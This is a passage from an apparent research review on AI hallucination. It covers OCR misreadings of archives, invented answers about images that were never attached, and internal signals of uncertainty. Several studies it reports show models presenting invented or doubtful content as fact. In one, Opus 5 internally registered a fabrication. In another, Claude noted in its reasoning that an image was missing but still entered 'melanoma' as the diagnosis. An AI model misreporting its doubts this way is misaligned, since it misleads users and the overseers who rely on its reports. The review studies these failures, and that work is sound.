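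| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 31.6% × 0.700 = 22.1% | 46 | −131 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 49.8% | 38.4% × 0.498 = 19.1% | 42 | −111 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 4.3% | 51.7% × 0.043 = 2.2% | 46 | 28 |

Artificial Analysis reported similar figures for an earlier version of the test. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and had a net score of 43, which implies that it got 24% wrong.

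Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score. Fable 5.1 gave 20 more right answers per hundred questions than Argon, but also 20 more wrong ones. Excluding partial answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of Argon's. The last column applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a confidence target of 0.9. Under that penalty, only Argon scores higher than a model that never answers.

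Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error would do. The extra right answers from Fable 5.1 may be worth the extra wrong ones to someone who can check each answer quickly, but probably not to someone who copies answers into a record without checking. Argon's result also weakens the claim that capable models have to guess, although it may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

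Defenders can reply that models that know more need to guess less often, and the newest results support them. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions on version 1.1 of the test right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. That is close to half of Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The best score when the test came out was 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Claude's lead at that time to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to knowing more.

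But Fable 5.2's 12% of wrong answers is more than half of the 21% of questions it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. The 12% matters more to a person asking a typical mix of questions, while the 57% is the better guide for someone whose questions mostly fall outside what the model knows. Unfamiliar material is like the second case, where the trend is much less reassuring. However, the test covers facts recalled from training, and a model that guesses at obscure facts may be more careful with a damaged page.

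Restraint can also vary within one model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% of Anthropic's own set of hard English questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. On questions in 12 languages, each drawn from a Wikipedia article that originally existed in only one of them, it was unsure on 55.2% and wrong on 12.1%. By Artificial Analysis's definition, its hallucination rate would be about 68% on the first test and 18% on the second. A model's record on one kind of unfamiliar question therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle another.

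This view is hardest to reconcile with evidence that models sometimes present answers as fact while internally registering them as doubtful or invented. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Its researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into short descriptions, mainly on an early version of Opus 5, in conversations that other checks had flagged as worrying. In some of these, the model was inventing facts, and the descriptions indicated that it internally represented the content as a fabrication. Because the conversations were selected, they do not show how common this is, but they suggest that the model sometimes made a sound inference and then misreported it. A rational reader, in the sense used here, must both weigh the evidence correctly and tell the user about its doubts.

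## Do systems misread only what is hard to read?

The views differ on where errors should occur. If a system falls back on its training when an input provides little information, or guesses when it is unsure, its errors should cluster in stained, faded and blurred passages. Defenders expect much the same, since a rational reader makes most of its mistakes where the evidence is weak. If so, someone checking a transcription could concentrate on the damaged parts of the page. But if these systems are indifferent to truth, as another view holds, they could change a clear word as readily as a smudged one.

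### The Uruguayan microfilm

The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most are typewritten reports and other papers from government agencies, and investigators use them to identify victims and reconstruct state violence. Gardella and colleagues ran 17 OCR systems on 175 of these pages. The scans are black and white without greys, and many have heavy noise or overlapping marks. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only systems they could run on their own computers, which excluded the leading commercial models.

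They scored each transcription by its character error rate (CER). This is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

The word error rate (WER) does the same with whole words. Four of the systems scored as follows:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
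|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR | Conventional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 made about a seventh as many character errors as Tesseract. Its median error rate was also less than a third of DocTR's, but its mean error rate was slightly higher than DocTR's.

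The median is the error rate of the middle page when the pages are ranked from best to worst, so a few very bad pages don't affect it. The mean averages the error rates of all the pages, so a few very bad ones can raise it sharply. Suppose a system has an error rate of 2% on nineteen pages and 185% on a twentieth. The median is 2%, but the mean is 223/20, or about 11%. A rate can exceed 100% because every added character counts as an error, and a system that gets stuck repeating a phrase can print far more wrong characters than the page contains.

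Karamolegkou and colleagues found a more extreme case in their tests on Arabic books. The vision-language model LightOnOCR got stuck repeating text on 49 of about 3,200 lines, where its error rate averaged 6,894%. Those lines alone raised its mean error rate from 234% to 335%, while its median was about 15%. A reader will notice such repetition at once, so these failures do less harm than their effect on the mean suggests.

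Gardella and colleagues then read the transcriptions and found four recurring kinds of failure. One was incomplete transcription. Some models skipped large blocks of text at the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others started correctly and then got stuck in a loop, often when they reached a long row of dots.

The models also corrected spelling, though not consistently. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected the typist's "avejas" (a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees") but left "permamentes" unchanged. A historian therefore can't tell from a transcription alone whether a spelling is the typist's or the model's. Surya made fewer corrections, but it often turned doubtful Spanish words into English ones.

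Another failure was adding text. One region of a page had no recoverable text, and most models filled it with plausible words despite instructions to mark unreadable text. Different models wrote different words. Their answers should have overlapped if faint traces of ink had guided them, so the words probably came from the models' priors. Models also added names to lists that were easy to read.

Finally, models replaced words with others that changed the meaning. The replacement was usually the same type of thing as the original, such as another person's name or another country. In most of these cases the text was clearly legible.

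That finding is the main evidence that systems also misread what is easy to read, but it has two weaknesses. Gardella and colleagues collected examples of swaps without measuring how often they occur. They also judged legibility by eye, while a system works from image codes that may have lost detail a person can see.

### What error rates miss

Suppose a typed page has 1,800 characters in 300 words, and one of the words is the surname Medina. Different errors on this page would have these effects:

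| Error | Wrong characters | CER | Wrong words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medina" becomes "Molina" | 2 | 0.11% | 1 | 0.33% |
| "Carlos Molina" appears in a list where nobody wrote it | 14, with a space | 0.78% | 2 | 0.67% |
| Twenty words have a "c" in place of an "e" | 20 | 1.11% | 20 | 6.67% |

The system that printed twenty stray letters did worst by either measure. Yet a reader could correct most of its errors at a glance, while the changed surname puts the wrong person in a police file. With Medina changed to Molina, the page will turn up in archive searches for Molina but not for Medina.

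Both rates count all errors of the same length equally, so Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and identifying numbers on each test page and scoring them separately.

A spelling checker would not catch many of these errors either. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that about 45% of the vision-language models' wrong readings of Arabic words were themselves real words, compared with 34% for Tesseract and 22% for Kraken, a conventional system trained on similar books.

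### Words altered on purpose

An archive can show that a model changed a legible name but not why, because nobody controlled the text on the page. Researchers at Amazon avoided this problem by making their own pages. In the first of two studies, Lee and colleagues altered some of the words in 1,706 documents, rendered the pages sharply, had seven systems transcribe them, and treated the altered text as the correct answer.

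The researchers altered words in three ways. "Standard" could become "sdanartd" with scrambled letters, "stsnbard" with look-alike letters, or "xkpmewqi" with random letters. About half of the documents came from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and in these the researchers altered an average of 167 words out of 1,361.

The word accuracy score combines the share of the system's output words that were right with the share of the page's words that it found. On the arXiv documents with look-alike letters, the large model Qwen3-VL-235B dropped 12.4 points, from 92.6 to 80.2, while Tesseract dropped only from 89.0 to 88.8. Qwen3-VL-235B was therefore more accurate than Tesseract on the clean pages but less accurate on the altered ones.

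Qwen's character-level similarity to the page fell by only 3.1 points. Restoring familiar words would cause a large loss in words but a small loss in characters, because a model that prints "standard" for "stsnbard" gets the whole word wrong but six of its eight letters right. Occasional misreadings of single letters would leave a similar gap, so Lee and colleagues also examined the wrong words themselves.

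When Qwen3-VL-235B failed to copy a word altered with look-alike letters, it printed the original word 80% of the time. If it had failed on 100 of 1,000 altered words, for example, it would have printed the original for 80 of them, or 8% of the total.

Look-alike letters are also an imperfect test of expectation, because a system can print the original word just by confusing similar shapes. Tesseract printed the original in 15% of its failures on words with look-alike letters, but never on scrambled words, where similar shapes are less of a problem. Qwen3-VL-235B restored the original in 69% of its failures on scrambled words, which is better evidence of expectation. Its rate was below 1% with random letters, since the altered word gave no clue to the original.

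In their second study, Lee and colleagues measured restoration as a share of all altered words. They highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, what the word was. The model restored 6.0% of the words with look-alike letters and copied 63% exactly. For scrambled words, it restored 4.9% and copied 69% exactly. Most of its other answers were off by a letter or two, so even a model that is prone to rewriting usually outputs something close to what is on the page.

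Some of the system's answers were words from elsewhere on the page. When asked to read an altered version of "health" in a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet, it answered "keto". When asked to read an altered "Leonardo" in an article about disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation".

When the systems transcribed whole pages containing scrambled characters, they also misread more of the unaltered words. Scrambling about 5% of a page's characters raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words from 0.40% to 2.93%. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash had the same error rate on clean pages, 0.35%, but on the unaltered words of scrambled pages, Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose to 2.18% and Gemini-3-Flash's to only 0.41%.

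Similar errors occur in other material. When Karamolegkou and colleagues thoroughly scrambled the letters in clear Greek and Arabic print, the vision-language models' error rates rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for conventional systems. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa", and models still answered with the usual words. When transcribing handwritten schoolwork, models corrected the students' mistakes, according to *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026). A teacher marking from such a transcription would credit answers the students never wrote.

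### How each view explains errors on clear text

Rewards can explain why a model would fill in an unreadable patch of microfilm, but not why it would change a legible name, since copying the name would have scored better. They may help explain why models correct spelling, because if the transcriptions used in training contain few misspellings, a model that corrects every apparent mistake will rarely lose points.

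The claim that these systems are indifferent to what is on the page fits the swapped names more easily. However, Qwen3-VL-4B copied most nonsense words exactly, and Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words in the second Amazon study. Their output depended closely on the page, which would be odd if they were indifferent to it. Indifference also doesn't explain why a model would rewrite one clear word and copy the next.

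The idea of a learned fallback explains this better, though not in its simplest form. It predicts the result for the unreadable patch, but the swaps on legible text count against it if "uninformative" means hard for a person to read. Lee and colleagues' second study suggests a different meaning. They compared the numbers inside Qwen3-VL-4B when it processed a scrambled word with the numbers when it processed the original word in the same place. The model restored 20 of 409 scrambled words, and 19 of those 20 were in the quarter of scrambled words whose numbers differed least from the original's.

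Word length had a related effect. The model restored about 9% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none of the 138 words with eight or more. Scrambling a long word generally changed the model's internal numbers more. All the words were equally sharp on the page, so the difference depended on how strongly the alteration registered inside the model. On this version of the view, text can be clear to a person and still give the system only a weak signal.

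Restoring a misspelt word can be sound reasoning when misspellings are rare. Suppose "problem" is 10,000 times as common in print as "prbolem", and the image favours "prbolem" by 1,000 to 1. The odds are still 10 to 1 that the page says "problem". But each English page in the scrambling test had about 44 scrambled words, so a rational reader who had already seen twenty would expect more and lower those odds.

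The defence works less well for names. If Medina and Molina are about equally common and nothing else in the document favours either, even modest evidence from the image should decide between them. A system that prints Molina for a clearly legible Medina has either lost that evidence or given far too much weight to something else.

There is some evidence that systems are becoming more robust. On altered English pages, Gemini-2.5-Flash lost up to 1.65 points of word accuracy, while the newer Gemini-3-Flash lost at most 0.23, less than Tesseract's 0.72. Model size alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Among Qwen3.5 models, the 27-billion-parameter version made fewer errors on clean pages than the 4-billion one, but scrambled words lowered their accuracy by about the same amount, 1.44 and 1.48 points.

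### Separating bad sight from strong expectation

A system could misread a legible "Medina" as "Molina" in two ways. The image codes may be too coarse to distinguish the names, so the system chooses between them from context. Or the codes may distinguish them, but the system may give more weight to which name is more probable. A sharper image or more codes would fix the first problem but not the second, which would require different training.

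Changing the context alone can't separate these explanations, because a system that sees badly will also follow the context. A better experiment would print each name in otherwise identical documents, vary the detail available to the system, and then repeat the test with the name alone on the page. Researchers would also train a simple classifier to identify the name from the image codes. The two explanations predict different results:

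| Test | If the codes are too coarse | If expectation outweighs them |
|---|---|---|
| Supply more detail | The swaps stop | Many swaps continue |
| Print the name with no text around it | The system still confuses the names | The system reads the name correctly |
| Identify the name from the image codes | The classifier fails | The classifier succeeds |

None of these studies ran the whole experiment on names, but several ran parts of it on other words. Liang and colleagues varied how much detail DeepSeek-OCR received and how predictable the text was. They replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and printed them clearly. With the fewest image codes, the replacements lowered the model's precision by 11.2 points, and it read "Squeaker" as "Square". With the most codes, precision fell by only 0.6 points. For these words, coarse codes seem to have been the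 main problem, and expectation mattered because those codes left the model so uncertain about the text.

More detail helped less with misspellings. When Liang and colleagues swapped two letters in a tenth of the words, the loss was 9.9 points with the fewest codes and still 4.2 points with the most.

Changing the instructions provides another test, because it can change how a model uses its image codes without giving it a sharper picture. Lee and colleagues warned Qwen3-VL-4B that the page might contain scrambled words and told it not to correct anything. The loss from scrambling fell from 2.04 points to 1.07, so the model must have received enough detail to copy some of the words it otherwise got wrong. However, the warning also raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

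Liu and colleagues found similar evidence inside the models, where some middle layers favoured the correct text even when the final answer was wrong. They picked the layer that focused most on the text in the image and mixed a small part of its output into the last layer. On their test of numbers, word fragments and rare words in photographs, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8. People scored 96.8, so the method closed only a small part of the gap.

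Another approach is to strengthen a model's expectations without changing its image encoder. In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) did this by training the rest of a small vision-language model to imitate the text-only language model it was built from. When they used imitation on all the training data, the average score on document and other visual tests was 0.461, compared with 0.592 after the same training without imitation. When they kept the data on documents and text in images but turned off imitation for that data, the score was 0.557.

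Stronger expectations could have lowered the scores by leading the models to replace improbable words with familiar ones, but these averages do not show whether that happened. The training may also have made the language model worse at using the image codes, which would produce similar scores.

The comparison by Karamolegkou and colleagues of each token's probability with and without the image gives another clue. They called the result the image gain:

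gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already written. A gain near zero means the token was about as likely without the image, so a wrong word with a low gain probably came from expectation. If a wrong word has a high gain, the image made it more likely, which suggests that the model misperceived the image.

In Greek, the median gain for whole-word errors was 0.17 for olmOCR-2, meaning the image made those wrong tokens only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median gain was 1.97, meaning the image made them about seven times as likely. The two models appear to have made the same kind of error for different reasons. In Arabic, whole-word errors had a lower gain than small errors in all three models tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B, for which whole-word errors had the higher gain in Greek.

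## Does a system register that an input is missing or unreadable?

A model that misreads a clear name may have lost detail when it encoded the image, or it may have relied too much on its expectations. Asking a model about an image that nobody sent is a simpler test because there is nothing to misperceive. Any description of the image is fabricated, and an honest reply has to mention that the image is missing.

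### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, birds and handwritten notes, and the prompts gave no warning that the image was missing. GPT-5 then checked each reply for any mention of the missing image or sign of doubt. A reply with neither counted as a mirage.

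Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When models were told to base their statements on the visual evidence, as researchers often do in tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

The replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

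Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind. They told it that one image was attached, but attached none. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two responses combined. Many of the diagnoses were serious, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

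The rate of mirages depends heavily on the set-up. Consumer chat apps produced fewer than the interfaces developers use to build products, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the rate in the apps back up. Software that adds such a line automatically could therefore cause a mirage whenever an upload fails.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Many benchmark questions can be answered without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them.

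Random guessing accounts for some of this. The VQA-RAD benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that gets 70% right with the scans would be expected to get 50% right by guessing, which is 71% of its original accuracy. The table uses the paper's counts for three multiple-choice benchmarks, and its last column excludes the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
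|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA | 20% | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 25% | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

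On these figures, images contributed more than the headline average suggests, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. But the models still answered far more questions correctly without images than would be expected by chance.

Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading vision-language model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers usually go with which wording, patterns the radiologists had no reason to study. The benchmark is therefore not a reliable test of vision, and the model's high score doesn't show that it can diagnose patients.

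To measure vision better, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. This eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since three models choosing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right with the images, which is worse than random choice. It had answered all of these questions wrongly from the text alone, so it seems to have repeated many of its wrong answers when it had the images.

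### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 questions without their images. They either asked the question as usual or added that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. The model had the same information about the subject either way. When told to guess, it was less accurate in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, more accurate in 5 and equally accurate in 2.

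The researchers infer that when the model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question. Otherwise, they think, it behaves as if the image were there and also exploits hidden patterns that link the benchmark's questions to their answers. This is plausible, since a question in its usual form looks more like the training examples.

The experiment shows that GPT-5.1 responds to being told that an image is missing, and that asking a model to guess is a poor way to find out which questions it can answer without the image. It doesn't show that the model formed anything like a picture, or that it failed to register the missing image when nobody mentioned it.

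The drop may also have simpler explanations. The researchers used only one model and one wording. The warning also came after instructions to answer from the image, so the prompt contradicted itself. Even small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

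### Diagnoses that changed with the patient

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested whether a description of the patient affects what a model invents. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole, telling them that one image was attached when none was. Most prompts gave an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or brown). He ran each version 100 times, which produced 11,700 responses. The models declined in about 82% of them and invented a diagnosis in 18%. These percentages come from Sapio (2026), *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where Vohra was a student.

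The patient description had a large effect on the answers. Claude always declined to diagnose the mole without one, but answered "melanoma" 94% of the time when the user was a 65-year-old white man. When 32-year-old Black men and women asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 77% of the time. For 65-year-old white men, its most common answer was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

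Real differences in risk may explain the direction of these shifts. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra notes that the experiment cannot show whether the shifts come from accurate knowledge of such differences or from bias in the training data. But differences in risk cannot justify a 94% rate of melanoma. Fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, according to a cancer centre that Sapio cites. Photographed moles are riskier than average, but most are still harmless.

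A better explanation is that the model falls back on what was common in its training data, which differs from what is common among patients. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. If a model answers as though a missing image were typical of its training data, it will report disease too often.

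### How 60% and 18% can both be right

The 18% is an average over three models with very different rates, so it depends heavily on which models were tested. Going by Vohra's figures, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its responses, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in less than 1%.

The form of the reply also differed. Asadi and colleagues let the models answer freely when they measured the 60%. Vohra required a form that asked whether an image was present and allowed the diagnosis to be left empty, which may have prompted the models to check. He also tested newer models. Gemini 3 Pro often named a disease in the earlier study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did in his, with a very similar prompt. Because both the model version and the form changed, it is unclear which made the difference, though Anthropic's own tests also found newer models better at noticing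 missing attachments.

A single word can change whether a model offers a diagnosis. When Vohra used "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of its responses to the older white man, but when he was said to have a "skin lesion", it declined every time. GPT-5.4 barely changed in a similar test, naming the same harmless growth in 62% of responses with "mole" and 65% with "lesion". A test that used only one of these wordings could therefore make Claude look either very unreliable or perfectly safe.

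In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the form's diagnosis field. A doctor who read the reasoning would have seen the warning, but software that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would have left it out.

### Noticing a bad image when asked to

Models often answer questions about useless images even though they can identify those images as useless. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired questions with the right image, a wrong image of a similar kind, a wrong image of a different kind, or a black rectangle. They asked 14 models first to answer as usual, then to answer and also label the image as related, unrelated or blank.

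The paper's mirage rate is a share of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the rate cannot exceed 75%. The first two columns of figures below show the rate as a share of the wrong and blank images only.

| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Labelled as related | All images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 87.8% |
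| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% | 34.7% |

The first column overstates the problem because it includes replies that correctly described the wrong image. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar automated judge with human labels, fewer than half of the replies it flagged were mirages. But even if half of GPT-5.4's flagged replies were harmless, it would still have produced mirages for about 48% of these images, twice the share it labelled as related. The three larger models evidently had information about the image that they often didn't use when answering. Gemma 3 4B may have lacked that information, or it may have been poor at following the labelling instruction.

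Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter judge, which also had a description of the image the model received. By that measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images of a similar kind and 24% of wrong images of a different kind. Blank images are the easiest to detect, since a simple program can recognise a black rectangle from its pixels. The high rate for blank images suggests that the model hasn't learned how to respond to them, not that it can't distinguish them from other images.

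A training experiment supports this. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of the model on ordinary questions with the right image, and on the same questions with a blank image and a reply declining to answer. In their test, mirages on blank images fell from 72% to zero, and the model didn't decline any question that had the right image. Because the image encoder was unchanged, it must already have been passing on enough information to identify a blank image. The model still produced mirages for 92% of wrong images, so it had learned to respond to blank images but not to check whether an image fits the question.

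### Why ordinary training leaves the signal unused

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer, A, given only the question, Q. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image, V, is known. Suppose the image always settles the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the image, ignoring it leaves a model with one bit of avoidable uncertainty. If 95% of such questions have the answer "yes", ignoring it leaves only 0.29 bits. A model therefore gains less from using the image when the answers are easier to predict without it.

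A more basic problem is that ordinary training data contains no missing or mismatched images, so how a model responds to one has no effect on its training loss. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate across all the blank and wrong images from 45% to 96%. Those examples taught it to answer every question about an image, much as training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions taught Llama 2 to make things up.

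Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect, raising its mirage rate from 45% to 90%. This supports the view that models guess because guessing is rewarded, though here the reward comes from examples that always contain an answer, even without a scoring rule that penalises abstention.

### Looking for the signal inside

Researchers can also look for the signal directly by training a probe to find it in a model's internal numbers. A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case with the property of interest than to a random case without it. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

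Miah and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activations to detect whether the image it was given matched the question. The probe's AUROC was 0.903, even though none of the mismatched images was blank. They also tested a common way of detecting uncertainty, which is to sample several answers to each question and measure how much their meanings vary. Its AUROC was only 0.606, so the activations were much better evidence of a mismatch than the variation in the answers.

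In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model is ignoring an image it has been given. They reworded each question four times without changing its meaning, and had two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, answer every version with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They then paired a mirage-like answer with a genuine answer to a different wording of the same question, so that a probe could not tell the two apart by topic alone.

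On questions about medical scans, probes that read the models' residual stream (the internal values passed from layer to layer) were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 62% for Ovis and 59% for Qwen. On two other benchmarks, the probes scored 65% and 68% for Ovis but only about 57% for Qwen. The internal values carry some signal beyond the wording of the answers, but it is too weak for a reliable alarm.

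A probe that used the difference between a model's internal numbers with and without the image did much better, scoring 97% and 96% on the medical scans. But the researchers had assigned the labels based on the model's answer without the image. If the numbers recorded without the image reflect a refusal, the label can be predicted from them, so this score may be weak evidence of what a model registers when it has an image.

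The labels are also uncertain. If a system prints "Clark" for a blank form and also correctly reads "Clark" on a clean one, the correct reading would count as mirage-like because the two answers match. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a rough guide and that their results are only correlations. They hypothesize that some mirages come from false visual content inside the model and others from text alone.

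### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active for names that the model could recall facts about, and others for names that it couldn't.

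An earlier version of *Do I Know This Entity?* reports that changing these features made the model decline questions about people it knew, and invent facts about unknown people when it would otherwise have declined. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, and features for known names suppressed that default. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact in question, it may answer anyway.

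This mechanism recognises names, not missing or unreadable text. It could help a model avoid inventing a biography of an obscure person called Medina, but it would not reveal whether the blurred surname on a form is Medina or Molina. A familiar name might even make the model more likely to answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a case closer to a missing input. Some of their questions came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others lacked a document needed to answer them. Before ten models produced their first word, the researchers compared the score of the likeliest token that would start an answer with the score of the likeliest token that would start an abstention:

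margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models registered that something was missing. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers traced the margin to a small set of components in each model, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers from about 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%.

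The models also abstained on about a third of the questions they could have answered, so eagerness to answer does not fully explain their errors. A small classifier trained on the same components raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and reduced wrongful abstentions to 13%. Much of the useful information was in the separate components, but the models lost it when they combined those components into a single decision.

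### Refusals without self-knowledge

A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions, some about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about these later events. It declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. The date in the question, rather than uncertainty about the answer, seems to have triggered the refusals.

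A probe can appear to detect ignorance when it is only recognising hard questions, so Kazei also compared each probe with classifiers that had only the question and facts about it, such as its length and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. But its advantage in predicting whether an answer would be right was 3 points or less, which could be noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on two other sets of questions was 21 to 25 points.

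Some small models may therefore have almost no usable signal that they are about to get a fact wrong, while others of similar size have a strong one. Kazei notes that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

Kazei then altered Qwen3-1.7B's internal numbers to push it towards refusal. Most wrong answers now opened like refusals, but only about a third of the replies ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The signal seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model knows.

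### Do the words show the doubt?

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of an answer warns users that it may be wrong. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, both with and without the key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

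Across the complete and incomplete versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

Hedges did carry some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Pick one wrong and one right answer at random, and there are three possible outcomes:

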